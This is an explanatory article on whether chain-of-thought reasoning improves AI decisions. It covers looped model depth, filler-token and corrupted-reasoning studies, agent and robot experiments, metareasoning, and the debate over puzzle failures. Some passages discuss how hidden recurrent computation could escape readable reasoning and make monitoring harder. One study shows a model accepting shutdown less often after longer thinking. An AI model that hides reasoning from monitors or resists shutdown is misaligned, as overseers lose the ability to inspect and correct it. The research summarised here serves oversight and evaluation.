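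Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models are becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He connects this with improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Others suspected a change in Astra's architecture.

### The dispute over Astra's depth

About two days before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The report compared the method to Geiping and colleagues' design, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong analysis. Pachocki responded on social media that the computational depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused but did not say whether Astra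 loops its layers.

Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* that OpenAI had used looping and that its researchers said they had limited it. Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, nor Pachocki's essay three days later mentions looping in Astra. OpenAI had therefore confirmed a limit on depth, but not that Astra used looping. Raschka considers it "highly likely" that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI could instead have added more ordinary layers.

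The limit allows both. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a number chosen only for illustration, Astra could apply up to 200. These could be 200 separate layers, 100 layers run twice, or 50 layers run four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops.

Raschka thinks the alarm was exaggerated, because looping is much like adding layers that share parameters. Larger models have always done more computing before each token, and they often write shorter reasoning because they make fewer mistakes. A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training and data. *Looped GPT-BERT* cautions that repeating layers is "not equivalent" to having the same number of separate ones. But this difference doesn't make looping more worrying at a given depth, since sharing parameters restricts what the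 extra layers can compute.

The more important difference is that developers can change the number of loops after training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. Such a dial is possible, since Geiping and colleagues' model can run with 8, 32 or 64 loops. An ordinary model has no such dial, so its developers would have to train new layers to make it deeper. Greenblatt also asked whether the design would make it natural to build much deeper models later. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

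It is unclear whether they would want to. Loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown, from an average of 32 in Geiping and colleagues' model to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. These figures come from an AI-written literature summary produced for the LessWrong analysis. They suggest that a few loops are currently the best use of computing power, but no published test covers models of Astra's size.

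Depth can also refer to the computation for either one token or a whole text, and Pachocki did not specify which. In an ordinary transformer the two are nearly the same if only readable text carries results back to the first layer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a looped design in which they can differ much more. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has room to store results from only five, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. The next token's first loop then reads results from the previous token's sixth. Each new token can therefore extend the sequence of computation by about six loops, and 100 tokens allow a sequence of about 600, although no single token gets more than ten. There is no evidence that Astra works this way, but a limit per token would not rule it out.

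Astra's results without written reasoning cannot settle the question. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from *Think Fast* that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT horizon. Astra's increase from 3.0 to 18.7 minutes is about 2.6 doublings, so twice as many layers (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2) could explain all of it. But the 1.3 figure is uncertain, and loops probably add less than separate layers, according to the post. Better training could also explain the increase without any extra depth, because large models in 2025 seem to have used only a small part of the depth they had.

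OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed this to greater intelligence, not architecture. Redwood Research thinks greater depth may have contributed. It wants companies to publish their models' depth by its measure, which they can calculate from the design before training begins. It also argues that a factor of two is not small, because ordinary models have deepened so slowly that doubling the depth by looping would amount to years of growth.

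## Evidence that thinking improves decisions

Reasoning models score higher on most tests than earlier models, but this alone does not show that their thoughts improve their decisions. The gain could come from their extra training. It could also come from the extra forward passes, in which case filler text such as a row of dots would help as much as written reasoning. And a model could reach the right conclusion in its reasoning but then act differently. The argument that thinking improves decisions therefore needs three premises: the same system does better with thought than without it, the content of the thought causes the gain, and the thought improves what the system chooses and does.

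### Search in board games

Game programs offered a clear comparison long before reasoning models existed, because many of them can play with their search switched off. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it normally uses this network to explore possible continuations. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues gave the program five seconds of search per move and measured its strength at 5,185 Elo, on the rating scale used in chess. When the same network simply played the move it rated most promising, it reached 3,055. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

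1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 2,130, the network without search would win about one game in 210,000.

Both versions use the same parameters, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. But search also shaped those parameters, because the network learned by imitating the moves that search selected. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that training can partly replace search in the board game Hex. With ten times as much computation in training, a system could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) studied MuZero in a wider range of environments and found that planning was most useful during learning. Thinking during training can therefore improve a system's decisions a lot even if further thinking at the time of a decision adds little.

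Board games are also better suited to thinking than most tasks are, because the rules are fixed, every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the search directly selects the move. A language model writing a chain of thought has none of these advantages.

### Training or longer thinking

Reasoning models became famous for their results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 15 problems per exam. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for o1 and GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores on the same year's problems for R1, R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as the other two.

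| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | Most common answer of several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 attempts) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 attempts) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | – |
| R1-Zero, start of training | 15.6% | – |
| R1-Zero, end of training | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | – |

The scores in the last column reflect a vote across many sampled solutions as well as the thinking within each one. OpenAI went further and had o1 solve each problem 1,000 times, then used a trained scoring function to choose among the answers, which raised the score to 93%. The single-attempt scores are the right ones for judging what one chain of thought contributes.

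Even those scores reflect differences in training as well as in length of reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 differ in both. V3 and R1 started from the same base model, but DeepSeek then trained them differently. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% through reinforcement learning, which both changed its parameters and lengthened its reasoning. The figures do not measure how well the finished model would do if its reasoning were kept as short as it was at the start.

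OpenAI separated the two causes by plotting o1's accuracy on AIME against the computation spent on reinforcement learning in one graph, and against the computation spent on thinking at test time in another. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computation axis is logarithmic, so each gain of the same size required multiplying the computation. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero included a rougher test. After about 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the length of R1-Zero's responses and its accuracy jumped. Training continued at the same time, but a sudden jump at that point suggests that the old limit had been limiting the model's accuracy.

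The gains were also uneven across tasks. R1 beat V3 by 41 percentage points on AIME and by 30 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It led by only five on SimpleQA, which asks for facts that a model usually can't derive if it never learned them. It did slightly worse than V3 on a test of following instructions exactly. In a blind comparison run by OpenAI, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. These results fit the idea that written steps help mainly when a problem has intermediate results to write down.

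### The same model with thinking on and off

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) shows another large improvement on the 2025 AIME, from 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models differ in data, architecture and training, so the improvement is weak evidence for the effect of thinking. The report also describes an experiment in which accuracy in mathematics, programming and science increased with the number of tokens the model could use for thinking.

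Two smaller models allow a more direct comparison, because developers can switch the models' thinking on and off. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* lists scores for both settings.

| Test | Flash, off | Flash, on | Flash-Lite, off | Flash-Lite, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 61.6% | 72.0% | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 78.3% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
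| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 41.1% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Finding items in long texts (MRCR) | 34.1% | 54.3% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| Facts (SimpleQA) | 25.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 50.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% | 27.6% |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) reports that these scores come from single attempts with no voting, and that Google averaged several trials on the smaller tests. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on luck, but it doesn't make a small test more representative. The 2025 AIME has 30 problems across its two papers, so Flash's gain of 10.4 points is about three problems.

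The model's parameters are the same in both settings, so this is good evidence that thinking helps with mathematics and long texts. The comparison probably understates the effect, since models often reason in the visible answer when their thinking is off. Flash probably did this in mathematics, because a score of 61.6% without any written reasoning would be remarkable.

### Effort levels in 2026

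In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and overtook Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. These scores are for the highest effort settings, so they don't measure how much the thinking adds.

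Scores at several effort levels are more informative, and they are available for the immediate predecessors of two of these models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 43 points at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two levels and 57 at maximum, so most of the gain came in the first step up from low effort. Using a different version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 58 points at its lowest setting to 66 at its highest. Its output grew from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, or about 3.5 doublings, so it gained a little over two points per doubling on average.

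These comparisons hold the model fixed, but an effort setting can change how often the model uses tools and how long its answers are, as well as how much it thinks. Oddly, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* gives the model 45 points without reasoning, two more than at low effort. This may be because the two scores come from different versions of the index, or because the model put its reasoning into its answers when it could not think privately.

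More text does not always mean better thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models achieve better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The benefit per token depends on the model, so a token count cannot measure the quality of a thought.

### Spending the same computation differently

The benefit of a long chain of thought does not seem to come from extra computation alone. *DeepSeek-R1* compares one long chain with many short attempts on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of sixteen GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though sixteen attempts use 11,376 tokens, more than R1 used. DeepSeek argues that this is because separate attempts cannot build on each other. Voting also cannot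 correct a mistake that the model makes in most attempts.

But GPT-4o is a different model and did not have R1's training. The comparison shows that drawing more samples from an ordinary model does not make it perform like a reasoning model. To show that one long thought is better than many short ones, a test would have to compare the two in the same reasoning model, using the same total number of tokens.

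### Dots instead of words

A more direct test is to replace the model's reasoning with meaningless filler tokens. This gives the model more positions at which to compute but no written results to read. Wei and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a row of dots, and it hardly helped.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that a transformer can learn to use dots that it produces before answering. They trained small models to look for three numbers in a list whose sum ends in zero. The list 2, 5, 3, 9 has a match because the first three numbers add up to 10. Models that had to answer immediately got worse as the lists grew, while models that produced dots first could still solve the longer ones. Dots suit this task because no check depends on the result of another, so a model can check many triples in parallel.

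The models could not learn to do this from training on dots alone. They also needed examples with the comparisons written out, and the comparisons had to be ones that could run in parallel. Filler is also limited in theory, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed and so cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. A transformer with filler remains within TC⁰, the class of problems it can solve without writing anything, so dots should not help it follow an unlimited list of swaps among five objects.

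Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had to answer 907 mostly easy math competition problems without writing any reasoning.

| What came between the problem and the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Repeated dots | 50% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| 300 words of meaningless Latin | 51% |
| The same problem, repeated | 51% |
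| Up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 91% |

The improvement from counting to 300 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). It remained when the prompt described the numbers as distractors that gave the model space to forget the problem, instead of extra space to process it, which suggests that the model wasn't just trying harder because of the description. The extra positions themselves seem to matter, perhaps because the model can use them for arithmetic.

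Filler accounts for about six of the 46 points that separate an immediate answer from a reasoned one. The filler and the reasoning were not matched for length, since the reasoning could run to thousands of tokens, but adding more filler would not close the gap because very long filler often made the models perform worse. So extra computation helps, but on these problems most of the gain requires text that the model writes for itself.

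The filler results show that an improvement after adding text need not come from what the text says. Silent thought could still occur in the hidden states above the dots.

### Corrupted reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge to the role of content. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* had explored it, and the correct path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every line a trained model wrote as well as its final path.

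Models trained with these records found many more correct paths than models trained on the paths alone, but they often reached a correct path after generating a record that broke the rules of A*. The researchers then replaced each training maze's search record with one from another maze, while keeping the original maze's correct path at the end. Models trained on these irrelevant records did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and they did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

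This is strong evidence against the common inference that a model must be following the reasoning it writes because training on such reasoning improved its answers. Here, the gain did not depend on the records describing the maze accurately. A reader who checked the models' intermediate text would have learned little about whether the path was right.

This result doesn't show that content never matters. The models were small, and the researchers trained them from scratch on a single kind of puzzle. Training on irrelevant records may have taught them to compute the path in their hidden states while they wrote, much as Pfau and colleagues' models did with dots. Or the models may have given the A* symbols meanings that differ from what a person would read. Stechly and colleagues changed the records the models learned from, but did not test the effect of changing a trained model's record just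 before it answers.

When He and colleagues did make that kind of change in their experiment on rearranging five objects, accuracy fell to chance. The two findings are compatible, because those models had too few layers to rearrange the objects without writing out the steps, while the maze models may have had another way to find the path. Evaluators therefore have to test whether the content of the thinking matters for each model and each task.

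### Agents that stop to think

Agents have to choose actions, often many in a row, rather than just answer exam questions. They can fail even if each piece of reasoning looks sensible, so thinking that improves exam results may not improve an agent's decisions. Thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with programming problems that have a single answer, but not with SWE-bench, where it had to find and repair faults in real software.

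In *The "think" tool* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on simulated customer service tasks when it had a tool that only records a thought. The model can call the tool between other actions, for example after looking up a booking and before changing it. In the benchmark, τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, must obey the company's policies and can alter a database, and its score depends on whether the database ends up correct. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37% to 57% when Claude had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline policies. On retail tasks, the tool alone raised it from 78.3% to 81.2%.

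The airline result shows that adding the tool and the examples together led to better actions, but the tool helped much less without the examples. Anthropic did not report a test of the examples without the tool, so some of the 20 points may come from the advice in the prompt rather than from the thoughts that Claude recorded.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers longer sequences of actions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels and in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

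| Effort | Notes only | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, raising the effort setting from "low" upwards improved play, but Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at "low". Its notes may have replaced private reasoning. They were dense and precise, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the order of its next moves, such as extending one mechanism and then retracting another. Notes like these count as thoughts under DeepMind's definition, so the "none" setting does not remove all thought.

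In these games, OpenAI's memory features made a far larger difference than effort did. Even with effort set to "none", they raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra produced little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, most of the improvement must have come from keeping a better record of the game. An agent's thoughts can guide its later actions only if they are still available to it.

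### Robots that describe the scene first

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces tokens that represent movements of a robot arm. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski and colleagues trained one such model, OpenVLA, to write a plan, the current step, the direction to move, and the positions of the gripper and relevant objects in the image before producing the movement tokens. When asked to put a carrot on a plate, it might write that it has to reach the carrot first, give the positions of the carrot and the gripper, and then write that the arm should move left and down.

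The researchers added these descriptions to existing recordings of robots, so the model saw no new demonstrations. On tasks that differed from its training, it succeeded 28 percentage points more often than ordinary OpenVLA. A version that wrote only about the task, without locating anything in the image, did worse. People could also correct a failing robot by changing its written reasoning in ordinary language, which is good evidence that the text guided the arm.

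Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from training. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen et al., 2025) compared several ways of using written reasoning in robots. A robot that learned to write out its reasoning but skipped this step when it acted still did considerably better than one that had never learned to. Learning to write the reasoning had taught the model to represent the scene more usefully. Reading the reasoning before acting helped the model use those representations, so reasoning at the moment of action also contributed. A comparison between a robot trained with reasoning and one trained without it measures both effects together.

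### Knowing and doing

The clearest failure of reasoning to reach action comes from a game with buttons. Each button pays out at random, some pay more on average than others, and the player wants to earn as much as possible. A player who always presses the best button so far may never discover a better one. A standard remedy adds a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried:

value = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

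where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose a player has pressed A ten times for an average of 0.6, B ten times for an average of 0.4, and C never. The formula gives A a value of 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37 and B a value of 1.17. For C, n is zero and the bonus has no upper limit, so the player should press C next.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues (2025) had Google's open Gemma 2 models play such games after working through a calculation of this kind. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, got the reasoning right 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed the button its calculation favoured only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In the example, it would work out that C was the right choice and then press A. The researchers call this the knowing-doing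 gap.

The gap shows that a correct thought does not always lead to a correct choice. It may be smaller in reasoning models, which, unlike Gemma 2, learned to reason by being rewarded for results. When Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models on the models' own reasoning and the payouts that followed, the models explored more and the gap narrowed, as one would expect if training by reward strengthens the connection between a thought and the action after it. Before such training, a model may have learned to explain the method and to pick a button as two separate skills.

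### Isolating the effect of a thought

Each of these studies leaves out something that another controls. A comparison that isolated the effect of a thought would use one model with fixed parameters, one prompt and one token budget, and change only the text between the question and the answer. Call the question x, the model's own thought z and a control text of the same length z′. The effect of the content is then

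P(correct | x, z) − P(correct | x, z′)

averaged over many questions and several thoughts for each. The model has to answer as soon as the text ends, because otherwise it could redo the reasoning in its visible answer.

The result depends on the control text. Dots give the model as many extra positions as a real thought, but they don't carry results from one pass to the next. A better control is a thought the same model wrote about a different question of the same kind, because it looks like normal reasoning and carries results, though they are for the wrong question.

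| Text before the answer | Extra positions | Carries intermediate results | Results concern this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Dots | Yes | No | No |
| Thought about another question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thought about this question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A control text can also make a model's own thoughts look more useful than they are, because dots may confuse a model used to reading sensible reasoning, and numbers from another question may mislead it. Comparing the results with the immediate answer in the first row helps to detect this. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with dots than with no text, so the dots evidently had not confused it. If a model did much worse with a thought about another question than with no text, it would be relying on whatever the text contained, and the drop would measure how badly a wrong thought can mislead it.

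Measuring the effect of training a model to write thoughts requires a second model that has never learned to write them. Chen and colleagues came close to this design. Some of their robots learned to write descriptions and used them, some learned to write them but skipped them, and others never learned to write them.

Tests of whether thought guides decisions should measure the model's action. In the button game, the experimenter would keep the history of presses and payouts the same and replace the model's calculation with one that favoured another button. If the choice changed with the calculation, the thought guided the choice. Gemma 2 often failed to act on its own correct calculations, so its choice would probably stay the same in many of these trials.

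## When further thinking is worth its cost

A thought can improve a decision and still not be worth having, because thinking takes time and money. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action an agent can choose to take or skip. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus the loss from the time and money it uses.

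### The value of computation

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to language models. Let b be what the agent currently believes and U(a | b) the expected worth of action a given that belief. A computation c changes the belief to some b′, which the agent cannot know in advance. The value of that one computation is

VOC(c, b) = average over b′ of [ max over a of U(a | b′) ] − max over a of U(a | b) − cost(c)

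The first term is what the agent can expect if it thinks and then takes the action that looks best, and the second is what it can expect if it acts now. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and stop thinking once no computation has a positive value. Hanna and Corrado's rule for choosing a thought action is a special case in which the only drawback of thinking is delay.

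Suppose action A is worth 10 for certain, and action B is worth either 0 or 18 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that doesn't think takes A and gets 10. If the agent first works out whether B is worth 0 or 18, it takes B half the time and gets 18, and otherwise takes A and gets 10. Its average result is 14. The improvement is 4, so thinking is worthwhile if the time and compute it uses are worth less than 4. If A were worth 20, thinking would gain nothing, because the agent would take A whatever it found out.

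In practice, thinking sometimes leads to the wrong conclusion. If the agent judges B correctly with probability q, then B is worth 18q on average when the agent concludes that it is worth 18.

| Reliability q | B's average worth after the verdict "18" | Average result | Improvement from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 55% | 9.9 | 10 | 0 |

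At 55% reliability, a sensible agent ignores the verdict and takes A. An agent that knows how reliable its thoughts are therefore loses only the resources it uses to think. But if an agent follows every verdict and its verdicts are no better than a coin toss, its average result falls from 10 to 9.5.

The formula also covers only the next computation. The full definition, explained in *Learning to select computations* (2017), assumes that the agent continues to think as well as possible afterwards, and subtracts the cost of all that thinking. Suppose finding out what B is worth takes two steps, each step costs 1, and the first reveals nothing by itself. An agent that looks one step ahead values the first step at −1 and stops, although the two steps together are worth 4 − 2 = 2. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) warns about this kind of underestimate, but its attempts to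 look further ahead did badly because prediction errors accumulated.

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect decisions about what to compute would often use more resources than they save, but that a little of this reasoning can still help. The drawbacks can also go beyond time and money. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), first published in 1987, Eric Horvitz includes the disadvantage to a physician of not understanding why an expert system recommends something.

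### Tasks that gain little from written steps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combines more than 1,200 comparisons from 110 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, a chain of thought added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

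Those were mostly ordinary models that researchers had prompted to reason. With reasoning models, thinking has since helped on a wider range of tasks. For example, it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find items in long texts.

Writing out reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. In one task, the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow them too. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering immediately. These two models differ in training, but GPT-4o also did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning also made models worse at recognising faces. It slowed their learning of categories with exceptions, because they kept looking for a simple rule.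 On three other tasks that people find harder when they deliberate, written reasoning did not consistently hurt the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that findings about people don't carry over to models when the human difficulty comes from a limit that models don't share, such as a small working memory.

### Longer thinking and lower accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a model gets worse the longer it thinks. In a controlled set-up, they asked for more or less thinking with phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget or effort level. In a natural set-up, each model answered every question five times, thinking for as long as it chose, and the researchers compared its shorter thoughts with its longer ones.

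In one task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. With little or no thinking, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With longer thinking, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractions were pieces of Python code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when the model determined its own thinking length. R1 may have written more because it was already struggling with the question, so the longer thinking may not have caused its mistakes. Claude also got worse when its thinking length was controlled, which is better evidence that longer thinking caused its errors.

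Models made a different mistake when a question resembled a famous problem. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models recognised the birthday problem and began calculating probabilities. OpenAI's o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added more distractions, probably because these made the famous problem harder to recognise.

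In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress. It behaved like the agent that trusts every thought, replacing a good first guess with a plausible but less reliable one. Showing the model examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

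On logic puzzles, the effect of longer thinking depended on whether the model or the experimenters chose the length. In the natural set-up, where the models chose, the longest attempts did worst. In those attempts, the models tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made. In the controlled set-up, where the experimenters chose, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its thinking grew longer.

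Longer thinking can also change a model's stated preferences. With longer thinking, the share of answers in which the model accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they thought for longer. Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answered questions about sound and did much worse when it reasoned at length. After training that rewarded good reasoning, its accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. When the training also penalized overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% after only 35 to 40 tokens.

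### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Thinking may also stop helping when problems get hard. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this with four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and it compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move.

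"The Illusion of Thinking" found that thinking did not help on the easiest puzzles and often just used more tokens. It helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on the hardest ones every model failed. The first two findings fit the value of computation, since thinking cannot improve a decision that is already right. Most of the debate about the paper has been over the failures on the hardest puzzles.

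**Accuracy collapses as puzzles grow.** On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve problems. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the collapse to limits on output. At ten tokens per move, however, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before that. Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

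Stopping early cannot explain most of the failures, because it would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

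Small, occasional mistakes explain more. They add up as they do in long lists of swaps, and each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make one.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with a steady error rate would seem to collapse on longer puzzles, even though it was no worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this on a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, much as expected if errors accumulate. The error rate isn't perfectly steady, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve.

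Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how to control such errors. They asked for each move in a separate request and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing 20 disks without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99%. The researchers' system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using a fairly small model without reasoning training. They had divided up the task themselves, so the result concerns carrying out a plan rather than finding one. It also shows that extra computation can be more useful for checking single steps than for producing one long thought.

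**Supplying the solution method does not help.** Shojaee and colleagues put the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that the models already knew the procedure from their training data, where it appears often. Lawsen's small test supports this, since several models could write a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. Apple's researchers then got the same result with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. Both results make sense if the models struggle to carry out the steps. The look-up test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models a complete plan that they only had to carry out. Without thinking, models made more mistakes once the text contained their earlier mistakes, and thinking removed this effect.

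**Some models fail even on short puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The first version of Apple's paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which Lawsen pointed out have no solution. The revised paper leaves these out and notes that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, though the larger boat makes them much easier.

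**Models think less when puzzles get too hard.** As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, models used fewer thinking tokens, even with plenty of the budget left. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a basic limit on what thinking can achieve. Stopping early could also be a reasonable decision, because more thinking isn't worth the tokens if it is very unlikely to produce a solution. A model that gives up for this reason should say so rather than present a wrong list of moves as its answer.

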